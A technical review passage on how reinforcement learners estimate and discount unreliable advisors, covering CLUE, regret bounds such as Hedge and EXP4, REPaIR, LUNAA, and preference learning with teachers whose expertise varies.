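The constants α₀ and β₀ act as initial counts of correct and incorrect suggestions. Love and colleagues set both to 1, so the estimate starts at 0.5. The formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each accuracy from 0 to 1 is. The curve narrows as suggestions accumulate.

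When a state with stored advice recurs, the learner follows the advice with a probability equal to its estimate of the advisor's accuracy. Otherwise, it chooses as it would without an advisor. This makes the learner cautious even when the advisor is good. Suppose there are eight actions, the estimate is correctly 0.8, and the learner's own choices are still random. The learner picks the best action 66.5% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.125), compared with 80% if it always followed the advice.

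As a further precaution, the learner ignores advice when the probability that the advised action is best falls below 0.25, twice the chance level for eight actions. If the estimate starts at 0.5, three suggestions in a row that look wrong lower it to 0.2, which is below this threshold.

### Tests on random decision problems

Love and colleagues tested CLUE on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 1,024 states and eight actions, for 80,000 trials. They compared it with a learner that had no advisor and with a naive learner that always followed advice. The simulated advisor gave advice only if the learner had recently been choosing badly and enough trials had passed since the last suggestion.

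The naive learner improved fastest when the advisor was always right, and CLUE came second. When the advisor was always wrong, the naive learner never found the optimal policy, while CLUE did almost exactly as well as the learner without an advisor. CLUE's final estimates of advisor accuracy were 0.914 for the advisor who was always right and 0.020 for the one who was always wrong.

In another test, seven advisors of different quality advised the same learner. CLUE ranked them correctly, but its estimates were too close to the middle:

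| True accuracy | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 |
| 0.1 | 0.184 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 0.75 | 0.645 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.820 |

One possible explanation is that each advisor gave only a few suggestions before the learner became good enough for them to stop. If each gave eight, and the action the learner rated highest was correct 90% of the time, the formula would reproduce all seven estimates to within 0.003, but Love and colleagues don't report either figure. The learner may instead have overrated suggested actions because it had tried them more often.

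The estimate applies to the advisor as a whole, so it can't remove an individual piece of bad advice. If a single advisor is right 80% of the time, CLUE keeps following that advisor's stored mistakes about 80% of the time, even in states where CLUE has since learned better. Tests of single advisors who were always right or always wrong can't reveal this problem. In *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, Love and colleagues describe a later version of CLUE that follows advice only when exploring, which allows it to surpass its advisors.

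### Illustrative calculations of speed

The speed depends partly on how much the learner trusts the advisor at the start. Suppose a designer expects "right" and "wrong" labels to be correct 80% of the time and gives this expectation the weight of ten observations, so that α₀ = 8 and β₀ = 2. If the true accuracy is 0.3, the average estimate after n labels is (8 + 0.3n)/(10 + n), which reaches 0.5, the level of guessing, after 15 labels. If the true accuracy is 0.45, it takes 60 labels. If the designer's expectation has the weight of 100 observations instead, these counts rise to 150 and 600.

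If the advisor with accuracy 0.3 suggested actions instead, and the learner followed each suggestion with a probability equal to its current estimate of the advisor's accuracy, it would follow between six and seven wrong suggestions out of the first 15, on average. In a task like the table-wiping robot's, where some wrong moves end the attempt, these could cause several failures.

Measuring accuracy without a prior expectation takes longer. If the learner correctly judges whether each of n independent pieces of advice is right, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nt²) that the measured accuracy is off by t or more. Keeping this bound below 5% requires about 1.84/t² pieces of advice, which is 185 for an error of 0.1 and 12 for an error of 0.4.

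For labels, the learner mainly needs to know whether the advisor's accuracy is above or below 0.5. It can tell that an advisor with C = 0.1 is below 0.5 after about 12 labels, but needs about 185 for one with C = 0.4. This delay does less harm because an advisor close to chance misleads the learner less per label.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For an accuracy near 0.5, the usual normal approximation gives about 96 pieces instead of 185. But with any method, the number needed rises steeply as the advisor's accuracy approaches chance. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, analyse a group of n experts who all guess, except possibly one with accuracy 0.5 + ε. A learner needs on the order of log(n)/ε² rounds to tell whether that expert is there, so halving ε quadruples the number of rounds.

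### When the learner misjudges the advice

These calculations assume that the learner can tell whether each piece of advice was correct. Suppose it judges correctly only with probability q, whether the advice is good or bad. The share of advice that it judges correct is then:

qC + (1 − q)(1 − C) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)C

With q = 0.6, a perfect advisor looks right 60% of the time and an advisor who is always wrong looks right 40% of the time, so the full range of accuracies spans only 20 percentage points instead of 100. To measure C as precisely as it could with q = 1, the learner must measure the share of advice that looks right five times as precisely, which takes 25 times as many observations. In general, the number of observations needed grows by a factor of 1/(2q − 1)².

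| Probability of judging correctly (q) | Increase in advice needed | Pieces to measure C within 0.1 | Pieces to measure C within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 185 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 290 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 740 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 4,600 | 290 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 18,400 | 1,150 |

These illustrative figures also assume that the learner has the true value of q and corrects for it. If 42% of advice looks correct and q = 0.6, the true accuracy is (0.42 − 0.4)/0.2, or 10%. CLUE doesn't make this correction, so more advice would only narrow its estimate around 42%. The figures are also too low if the learner and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, as can happen when the advice has shaped the learner's values.

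A new learner has little experience, so q starts near 0.5 and the learner finds out almost nothing about the advisor from each piece of advice. If q is 0.6 for the first 100 pieces, together they provide as much evidence as four pieces judged without error. The learner is also most likely to follow advice at this stage, because its own values give it little reason to choose anything else. It therefore discounts an unreliable advisor most slowly when bad advice does the most harm. Love and colleagues name early misjudgements as a major limitation of CLUE.

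At first, a learner's trust in its advisor depends more on the designer's assumptions than on the evidence. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, a robot's "self-confidence" is the probability that it questions a suggestion that contradicts its own values. This probability starts near zero and rises with experience, so the robot begins by accepting almost everything the person suggests.

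CLUE could make the opposite mistake. If a new learner with eight actions can only guess which is best, any suggestion has a one-in-eight chance of matching its guess, whether the advisor is perfect or useless. The first three suggestions would all look wrong 67% of the time, and three apparent mistakes are enough to make the learner ignore the advisor. This protects it from bad advice but could delay its use of good advice.

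One remedy is to reassess old advice once the learner has learned more, as Yamagata and colleagues' method does whenever the learner returns to a state.

A learner can also verify a small sample of advice independently. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) describes a learner that receives scores from several evaluators in every round but updates its trust in them only in occasional audit rounds, when it obtains a more reliable score. If the audits are perfectly accurate, checking one piece of advice in 25 provides as much evidence about accuracy as judging every piece with q = 0.6. Unlike the learner's own judgements, audits can be as accurate at the start of learning as at the end.

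### How strong should the prior be?

A weak prior lets the learner react quickly, but a few apparent mistakes can discredit a good advisor. With α₀ = β₀ = 1, three apparent mistakes at the start bring the estimate below CLUE's threshold. With α₀ = 8 and β₀ = 2, it takes 23 such mistakes. If the learner judged suggestions perfectly, an advisor with C = 0.8 would get the first three wrong less than 1% of the time. The stronger prior therefore protects a good advisor mainly from the learner's early misjudgements, but it also makes the learner slower to discount a bad advisor.

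If advice is scarce, the prior may never lose its influence. *MDForge* (2026), a system for designing molecular simulations, has several expert agents vote on a design before it runs, then checks each vote against the outcome. It uses the same uniform prior as CLUE, but checks each expert at most five times per task. The estimate therefore stays between 1/7 and 6/7, and by Hoeffding's bound, five observations measure accuracy only to within about 0.6. *MDForge* acknowledges that the estimates have not converged and treats them as a soft correction that gives a clearly bad expert less weight than a reliable one.

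### Advisors who change

An advisor's accuracy can change over time. People get tired, lose interest or learn the task, and a software advisor may change with an update. CLUE's count gives old and new suggestions the same weight, so after a long good record, its estimate falls slowly when accuracy declines. Suppose an advisor is right in 180 of the first 200 suggestions, and its accuracy then falls to 0.3. Even if the learner judges every suggestion correctly, its estimate takes another 400 suggestions to fall to 0.5.

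The later version of CLUE replaces the count with an average that gradually forgets:

new estimate = (1 − δ) × old estimate + δ × x

Here x is 1 if the latest suggestion looks correct and 0 if it doesn't, and δ is the forgetting factor. With δ = 0.05, the estimate in the same example falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after about 22 suggestions instead of 400. But it is never more precise than a simple average of 39 suggestions, however long the advisor's record. With δ = 0.01, that limit rises to 199 suggestions, but the estimate takes about 110 suggestions to fall to 0.5. Yamagata and colleagues' decay factor of 0.98 involves a similar trade-off.

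The best δ depends on how often the advisor changes, which the learner could also try to estimate. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* used such a model to describe how people learn from an advisor in a prediction game, tracking both the accuracy of the advice and its volatility. One player's trust adapted when an advisor who had been helpful in the first half became misleading in the second. This suggests that a learner could forget slowly while the advisor seems stable and quickly after signs of change, though it would need enough advice to tell a real change from a run of bad luck.

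### When an ignored advisor stops yielding evidence

Forgetting helps an improved advisor only if the learner still receives and assesses the advice. CLUE does better here than a learner that asks only advisors it trusts, because CLUE still scores suggestions it ignores. But it scores them with its own values, so a good suggestion may keep looking wrong until the learner has tried it.

The problem is worse when advice costs money or takes a person's time, since a learner that stops asking gets no new evidence. *MADDM* (2023), which selects paid advisors for yes/no decisions, warns that relying on seemingly good advisors too early can lead to poor decisions. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each advisor's Beta distribution and treats it as the advisor's accuracy for that decision. Starting from a uniform prior, an advisor with one correct answer and four wrong ones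 has an estimated accuracy of 0.29, but the draw still exceeds 0.5 about 11% of the time. With ten correct answers and 40 wrong ones, it almost never does. The learner can therefore keep trying a new advisor after early mistakes but eventually stops paying a bad one. If accuracy can change, the learner also has to give older answers less weight, or it will miss an advisor's late improvement.

### Guarantees without a model of accuracy

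Another branch of learning theory avoids estimating advisors' accuracy. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues studied a program that predicts a sequence of yes/no outcomes from the predictions of several experts, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. They measured the program's *regret*, the difference between the number of mistakes it makes and the number made by the best expert in hindsight.

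*A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) presents Hedge, an algorithm that gives each expert a weight and follows experts in proportion to their weights. After each round, Hedge multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and η sets how quickly the weights change. With N experts, T rounds and η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2).

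A learner with one advisor can treat its own fixed fallback policy as a second expert. Over 10,000 rounds, its total loss is then at most 59 more than that of the better expert, or about 0.006 per round. The bound holds whether the advisor's errors are repeated, drifting or deliberate, and the learner doesn't need to know the advisor's accuracy.

Hedge resembles the Bayesian calculation in Advise. If each expert is either right or wrong, setting η to log(C/(1 − C)) gives the same weights as Bayes' rule would if exactly one expert had accuracy C and the others were guessing. In the example, η is about 0.024, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.506. Each round therefore counts as very weak evidence, which protects Hedge from misleading streaks but makes it slow to discount a bad advisor. If the advisor's loss is 0.3 higher per round than the fallback policy's, its weight takes about 650 rounds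 to fall to 1% of the fallback's.

Hedge also requires every expert's loss in every round, but a learner usually sees only the result of the action it took. EXP4, from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, estimates the experts' losses by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action. If an action had a 10% probability of being chosen and led to a loss of 1, EXP4 assigns a loss of 10 to every expert who recommended it and 0 to the others. These estimates are correct on average, so EXP4 can update the weights as Hedge does.

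*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an upper bound of 2√3 × √(TK ln N) + 1 on the expected regret of EXP4 with K actions, T trials and N experts. For a problem the size of Love and colleagues' tests, with eight actions, 80,000 trials, one advisor and one fallback policy, the bound is about 2,300, or 0.03 per trial if losses run from 0 to 1. Over 100 trials, it is 83 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing at the stage when discounting is slowest.

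These bounds apply to the average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do worse. *Explore no more* (2015) gives a variant, EXP4-IX, with a bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 95%, the bound is about 6,900 for the same 80,000 trials.

Lower bounds on regret show how much room there is for improvement. Chase and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many experts as actions, no algorithm can improve on regret of order √(TK log(N/K)) in the worst case. With fewer experts than actions, the best possible order is √(TN), which is 400 for the example, ignoring a constant factor.

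A learner with low regret can still make bad decisions. If all the experts are bad, it may do no better than the least bad of them, so it needs a reasonable fallback policy. The basic guarantee also compares the learner with one expert for the entire run, so it doesn't ensure that the learner will adapt if the best advisor changes partway through. *Collective Intelligence in Decision-Making with Non-Stationary Experts* criticises existing methods for handling experts whose skill changes, because they aim only to match the single best expert. Its own method combines several experts and adapts to changes in their skill.

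### When actions have lasting effects

The guarantees suit CLUE's independent trials better than they suit Pac-Man, where one bad move can spoil the rest of the game. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how standard regret can miss such damage. In their example, one first action leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does, while any other first action leads to no loss in later rounds. A learner that takes the bad action first still has zero standard regret, because every alternative would have lost just as much in each later round. Standard regret holds the learner's actual history fixed, so it doesn't count the losses that a different first action would have avoided.

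Arora and colleagues therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by following the alternative from the beginning. In the example, if the learner takes the bad first action with probability p, its policy regret is about pT. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T when the effects of actions can last indefinitely.

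If an action's effects disappear after a fixed number of rounds, m, the learner can keep each choice for a block of more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss. Earlier choices then affect only the first m rounds of each block. With a fixed set of actions, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464, compared with 100 for the usual √T, again ignoring constants.

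An advisor who reacts to the learner creates the same difficulty. Even the simulated advisor used by Love and colleagues gives more advice when the learner does badly, so a different policy would have received different advice. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) rejects standard regret for opponents that adapt. It instead compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given the responses that policy would have caused.

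In a game that restarts, the learner can treat each game as one round. It decides at the start whether to follow the advisor or its fallback policy, and scores that choice by the game's total reward. This score includes any damage a bad move does later in the game, but the learner gets only one observation per game. By Hoeffding's bound, measuring the advisor's win rate to within 0.1 would take about 185 games, more than half of the 300 in Griffith and colleagues' main test.

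Simple bandit methods can quickly learn to ignore advice that is bad enough. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested several on a grid where good advice led east and south towards the goal. When adversarial advice rewarded moves west and north, the learners soon ignored it. The paper also tested "friendly" advice that led to a nearer goal with a smaller reward. Such advice could be harder to discount, because following it earns a reward early, before the learner has found a better one to compare it with.

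## What if an advisor is reliable in some situations and not in others?

Many advisors make most of their mistakes in particular situations. A person who doesn't know how far a robot's joints can turn will recommend impossible movements near the limits and give good advice everywhere else. A learner that uses a single accuracy value for such an advisor will trust the advice too little in some states and too much in others.

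Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran into this problem when a vision program advised a robot arm that was learning to pick up a cup. The arm moved its gripper over a table divided into 16 squares, and the program labelled a move "right" if it brought the gripper closer to the cup and "wrong" otherwise. The gripper completely hid the cup from the program's camera in a quarter of the squares and partly hid it in another eighth. When the cup was hidden, the program could label good moves "wrong".

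Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time in 12 of the squares and 20% of the time in the other four, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If Advise uses the overall figure everywhere, each label in the good squares gets about 40% of the weight it should. In the bad squares, the learner treats labels that are usually wrong as usually right. Ten labels on an optimal action there give an average net count of −6. From that count, the learner puts the odds at about 1,100 to 1 against the action, when they should be 4,096 to 1 in favour.

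A running average of accuracy, like the one Yamagata and colleagues use, doesn't solve this, because it reflects whichever states the learner has visited recently. A separate accuracy for each square wouldn't describe the camera either. If the program labels every move "wrong" in a blocked square, its accuracy there is 0 for good moves and 1 for bad ones, and reversing its labels would only make every move look right. The learner has to judge the labels separately for each action in each state.

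### Checking each label against the best result

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe such tasks as an *imperfect feedback Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward and the discount factor. They add the correct feedback, F*(s, a), which would lead a learner to the optimal policy, and the feedback that the advisor actually gives, F(s, a). A corruption function, Γ, connects them:

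F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

Γ may reverse labels near the joint limits, but it leaves them unchanged elsewhere. The algorithm REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) tries to undo Γ's effect on each label.

REPaIR judges each label by the highest total reward of any episode that included it, scaled to a number between 0 and 1:

g = (best total − lowest stored total) / (highest stored total − lowest stored total)

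Trust in a "right" label is g, and trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − g. If trust is at or above an upper threshold, the learner keeps the label. If it is at or below a lower threshold, the learner reverses the label, and in between it discards it. For policy shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds to 0.05 and 0.35, which gives these results:

| Scaled best total, g | "Right" becomes | "Wrong" becomes |
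|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | Right | Right |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | Right | No label |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Right | Wrong |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | No label | Wrong |
| 0 to 0.05 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the top and bottom rows, the advisor's label makes no difference because the learner replaces it with its own label, based on the reward. This lets REPaIR cope with a camera that labels everything "wrong", but it also means that the corrected label gives the learner no new information.

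The rule can also misjudge actions that waste time without doing lasting harm. In the simulated task, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. Ending it correctly earned 100 points, ending it at any other time lost 10, and every other action lost 1. The best possible total is 94. If the learner needlessly takes an object out, puts it back and then finishes, it scores 92. If the lowest stored total is −20, g is 112/114, or 0.98, so REPaIR changes the advisor's label for the removal from "wrong", which was correct, to "right".

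### What REPaIR gained and what it cost

In the simulation, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and chose the states at random. They added REPaIR to three methods: control sharing, action biasing and the version of policy shaping that Cederborg and colleagues used. They ran each method without REPaIR at ten trust settings between 0 and 1, and with REPaIR only at 0.8. Each result is an average of 30 runs of 100 episodes.

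The table shows how many of the ten settings did significantly worse than REPaIR and how many did significantly better. The rest did about as well as REPaIR.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 beaten, 2 better | 7 beaten, 2 better | 5 beaten, 4 better |
| 20% | 7 beaten, 2 better | 7 beaten, 1 better | 6 beaten, 0 better |
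| 40% | 8 beaten, 0 better | 10 beaten, 0 better | 10 beaten, 0 better |
| 60% | 0 beaten, 4 better | 3 beaten, 4 better | 5 beaten, 3 better |
| 80% | 0 beaten, 4 better | 3 beaten, 3 better | 5 beaten, 2 better |
| 100% | 3 beaten, 5 better | 1 beaten, 6 better | 6 beaten, 3 better |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues count a quality level as a success if REPaIR matched or beat more than half of the settings. By this standard, it succeeded at five of the six levels for control sharing, five for action biasing, and all six for policy shaping. The standard is lenient, since the 60% and 80% levels count as successes for control sharing even though REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four.

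REPaIR helped most at 40%, where any fixed level of trust is wrong in a large share of states. When feedback was perfect, it did worse than half the settings for control sharing and six of the ten for action biasing. A learner that trusted the advisor could use every label immediately, while REPaIR discarded or reversed some of them.

REPaIR beat a learner that received no feedback only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or 80% for control sharing. When no states had correct feedback, a learner could have got perfect advice by reversing every label. But REPaIR can reverse labels only after it has found high-scoring episodes, so with a bad advisor it mostly limited the harm from incorrect feedback.

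Two details of the set-up also favour REPaIR. The ten settings include very low ones, which a designer who expected a fairly good advisor would not choose. The influence of advice in control sharing and action biasing was also set to fade by only 0.01% per episode, or about 1% over the whole run. Faster fading could have protected these methods from bad labels, as it did in Bignold and colleagues' experiments.

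On the real robot, policy shaping with REPaIR scored an average of 1,788 for the area under the learning curve, a measure of total reward during learning. Without REPaIR, it scored 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. These differences were not significant (p = 0.44). Each method had only five runs of 40 episodes, and the results must have varied widely if even the gap between 1,788 and 1,027 could be due to chance. The test shows that a robot can learn with REPaIR, but gives little evidence that REPaIR helps it learn faster.

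### Looking for signs of doubt

Reward arrives at the end of an episode, so REPaIR can't assess a label the first time it appears. But a person's behaviour may reveal a doubtful answer immediately. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) combines reward and behaviour in an algorithm for action advice called LUNAA. The algorithm calculates three scores between 0 and 1 for each suggested action in each state.

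- *Self-consistency* depends on how many of the last ten suggestions in that state named the same action. If half or fewer did, the score is 0. If nine out of ten did, it is 0.8.
- *Retrospective optimality* is the highest total reward of any episode that included the suggestion, scaled as in REPaIR.
- *Behavioural cues* are the person's response time and facial movements. A slow answer or a lot of facial movement lowers the score.

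Trust is the lowest of the three scores. The learner rejects a suggestion with a probability of either 1 − trust or its "self-confidence", whichever is higher. Self-confidence is the same in every state and rises with the number of episodes.

Taking the minimum means one bad score is enough to discredit a suggestion, however good the other two are. This catches more bad advice but also rejects more good advice. If each score independently flagged 10% of correct suggestions as bad, the learner would distrust about 27% of them. LUNAA also can't recover information by reversing bad advice, the way REPaIR does by reversing labels, because when there are four possible moves, knowing that "left" is wrong still leaves three.

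Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA on a 4 × 5 grid with a goal worth 100 points and fires worth −100. A simulated advisor gave correct advice in every square but one. They compared LUNAA with a learner whose self-confidence also grew over time but whose trust didn't depend on the state.

In one test, the advisor suggested a random wrong move each time the learner reached the bad square. LUNAA, using only self-consistency and retrospective optimality, learned significantly faster than both the time-based method and a learner without advice. In another test, the advisor always said "up" in that square. LUNAA then did no better than the time-based method (p = 0.605), and both learned significantly more slowly than the learner without advice, even though the advice was correct in every other square.

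Advice that repeats the same mistake is perfectly self-consistent, so only retrospective optimality can reveal the mistake. Scherf and colleagues explain that this score becomes useful once the learner has found a better result than the advice produces. That may take a long time if the learner keeps following the advice.

They then added simulated behavioural cues, which marked wrong advice as uncertain and correct advice as certain, with an error rate of 5%. With these cues, LUNAA learned faster than all the alternatives, even when the wrong advice never changed. It still learned faster than the learner without advice when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but more slowly when half of the wrong advice looked certain. These results depend on an advisor who hesitates when the advice is wrong, which real people may not do.

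### When people are confidently wrong

Scherf and colleagues also had 28 people advise a robot that sorted objects into boxes. In the first task, the robot had to sort by weight, which only it could sense, by lifting the object. The objects and the box labels were blue or orange, so most people would assume that the robot should sort by colour. Participants gave good advice on the general steps, such as going to the object and grasping it, but often named the wrong box.

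The robot learned from recordings of this advice for eight episodes and then continued on its own. LUNAA, again without behavioural cues, learned significantly faster than both the time-based method and a learner without advice. This seems to contradict the grid test, since sorting by colour is a fixed misconception. The likely explanation is that the robot's description of the state included weight but not colour. Someone who always sorted by colour would therefore name different boxes for objects of the same weight, which would lower their self-consistency score.

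Response times can be a misleading sign of how reliable advice is. When people were not told whether the robot had sorted correctly, they gave their worst advice on the sorting questions, yet answered them slightly faster than the other questions (median 1.60 versus 1.81 seconds). When they did learn the outcome of each episode, they answered the sorting questions more slowly than the others.

In a second task, people had more reason to be unsure of their answers. They knew that the robot was sorting by weight into light, medium and heavy boxes, but not the weight limits for each box. They could see what each object contained, such as feathers, stones or screws. Their median response time was 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for objects they had practised with. Facial movement was less useful because, although it differed significantly between familiar and unfamiliar objects,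 the difference was too small to separate certain answers from uncertain ones. Scherf and colleagues also excluded seven people from this analysis because their beards interfered with the measurements.

Behavioural cues therefore indicate doubt, which is related to error but distinct from it. They could help with an unfamiliar object, but they would not have lowered the robot's trust in people who were sure that colour was what mattered. The comparison of learning speeds with human advice did not include the cues, so the only evidence that they help a learner comes from the simulation.

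Later work by the same group improved the detection of doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) recorded 27 people as they judged which of two fruits was heavier or which of two images contained more dots. After each answer, the participants rated their certainty. A classifier used response time, face, gaze, head movement and voice to predict whether they had felt certain, and it was significantly more accurate than ten people who watched the recordings. Participants felt less observed when a robot asked the questions, but this did not significantly affect the classifier.

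To use such a classifier on a new advisor, a robot would need a short calibration session or a gradual estimate of what is normal for that person. This is because the study scaled each person's measurements by the smallest and largest values among all of that person's answers, which a robot doesn't have at the start.

Lisa Kempf (formerly Scherf) and colleagues returned to the learning problem in *Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study with 26 participants. They paired an uncertainty classifier with five ways of estimating how far the robot should trust its own policy. In LUNAA, that trust rose on a fixed schedule, whether or not the robot had any experience of the state.

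### Advisors who state their own uncertainty

It may be simpler to ask the advisor how uncertain each piece of advice is. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an advisor rates squares on a map from −2 to +2, and each rating has an uncertainty, u, between 0 and 1. The method converts each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. A rating of +2 with u = 0.5 gives a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The learner then merges this opinion with its own probability of moving to that square.

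Under the merging formula, a rating of +2, the most positive, divides the odds of a move by u, and a rating of −2, the most negative, multiplies them by u. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four moves, a rating of +2 for one of them with u = 0.5 doubles that move's odds and raises its probability to 0.4. The learner then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1. In Advise, a "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), so for these two ratings an uncertainty of u has the same effect as an assumed accuracy of 1/(1 + u).

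The experiment used a grid of 12 × 12 squares in which a fifth of the squares were holes. The learner earned 1 point for each goal it reached in 10,000 episodes. One of the researchers, who knew the whole map, rated either 10% or 5% of the squares before learning began.

| Uncertainty, u | Equivalent accuracy | Reward, 10% rated | Reward, 5% rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
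| 0.4 | 0.71 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A learner without advice earned 698. From u = 0.6 upwards, the advantage over that learner was no longer statistically significant, even where the average was five times as high, so individual runs probably varied widely.

The results show that discounting good advice hurts a learner, but not whether stated uncertainty helps it avoid bad advice, because the researchers set u themselves and applied the same value to every rating from a well-informed advisor. Stated uncertainty is useful only if it is higher where the advisor makes more mistakes. Griffith and colleagues had already warned against confusing an advisor's confidence with accuracy, and the people who sorted by colour illustrate why.

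The paper also suggests calculating u automatically, for example from the distance between the advisor and the square in question. This suits an advisor who knows only their immediate surroundings. It covers every state without requiring evidence from each one, but the designer must know what causes the mistakes.

A learner can check an advisor's stated uncertainty by measuring accuracy separately for "certain" and "unsure" advice. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time when certain and 60% of the time when unsure, and each kind makes up half of the labels. A learner that ignores the difference measures 75% accuracy and gets 0.19 bits per label. A learner that separates the two kinds gets 0.28 bits per label on average, and it needs only two estimates, however many states there are. If the advisor is wrong more often when certain, the learner can adjust for that too.

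### Expertise in some comparisons but not others

The same problem arises when advisors compare two behaviours. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, extended the β model of human choice, in which mistakes become less frequent as β grows. They let β depend on the pair of behaviours under comparison:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(first, second) × [r(first) − r(second)]))

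Here r is the true reward of each behaviour. If the rewards differ by 2, a teacher with β = 1 chooses the better behaviour 88% of the time, while a teacher with β = 0.1 does so only 55% of the time. Each simulated teacher's β was highest in its area of expertise and fell towards zero with distance from that area.

They tested this with PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward function from comparisons, here made by four simulated teachers, and trains an agent on it. When PEBBLE picked a teacher at random for each comparison, the agent earned an average reward of 396 on cart pole and 259 on a walking task. When PEBBLE always picked the teacher with the highest β for that comparison, the agent earned 756 and 890. The cart-pole result is less certain, because each average covers only five runs and the standard deviation was above 330 in both conditions.

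Choosing the right teacher doesn't help when no teacher understands the comparison, which can happen when the two behaviours belong to different areas of expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore also tried asking teachers to compare only similar behaviours. This raised the reward from 890 to 950 on the walking task but lowered it from 756 to 580 on cart pole, possibly because comparing very similar behaviours reveals little about the reward. Favouring pairs that were both similar and hard for the reward model to predict gave 939 on the walking task and 794 on cart pole.

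All these gains depend on the learner knowing every teacher's β for every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that this isn't feasible with real people, and that their early attempts to solve the problem suggest it is difficult. The simulated teachers were also relatively harmless because they guessed outside their expertise, whereas a person with a misconception may be wrong nearly every time.

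According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the method in *Improving reward learning by estimating annotator expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural reward model and learns a reliability β(s) for each annotator at the same time, from a fixed set of preferences. The main experiments assume that no annotator is adversarial, so β is never negative. The method also uses a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

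Some outside help of this kind is hard to avoid, because preferences in the β model reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. If an annotator chooses one answer 60% of the time, the product is 0.41. The annotator may be reliable (β = 1) and see little difference between the answers, or may be unreliable (β = 0.1) when the difference is ten times as large. When β is the same everywhere, this ambiguity affects only the overall scale of the reward, which doesn't change the best policy. But when β varies by state, the learner can mistake states the annotator doesn't understand for states where the choice hardly matters.

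A second annotator helps if both judge the same comparisons. If the second chooses the same answer 95% of the time, the product is 2.94, so the second annotator is about seven times as reliable in that area. This gives the ratio of their reliabilities, but not the size of the reward difference.

### How finely to divide the task

To trust an advisor more in some states than in others, a learner needs evidence from each state. REPaIR's simulated task has 153 possible combinations of bin contents. By the bound used earlier for a single advisor, measuring one accuracy to within 0.1 takes about 185 labels whose correctness the learner can judge. Measuring it separately in all 153 states would take about 28,000 labels, but a run lasted at most 10,000 steps. REPaIR needs fewer labels because it doesn't estimate a rate. One good episode is enough to change whether it treats a label as correct, so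 it adjusts quickly, but a lucky episode can easily make it misclassify a label.

A compromise is to start each state at the advisor's overall accuracy and let local evidence gradually take over:

accuracy in state s = (correct in s + k × overall accuracy) / (labels in s + k)

The constant k sets how many local labels carry the same weight as the overall accuracy. With k = 10 and an overall accuracy of 0.8, one apparent mistake in a new state lowers the estimate there to 0.73, and six in a row lower it to 0.5. With k = 0, the first mistake would lower it to zero. When a state has little evidence, its estimate stays close to the overall accuracy, so the learner can still use a good advisor's advice in a state it has never visited. But the learner will also trust the advisor the first few times it enters an area where the advisor is unreliable, and with this formula it must discover that unreliability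 separately in every state of the area.

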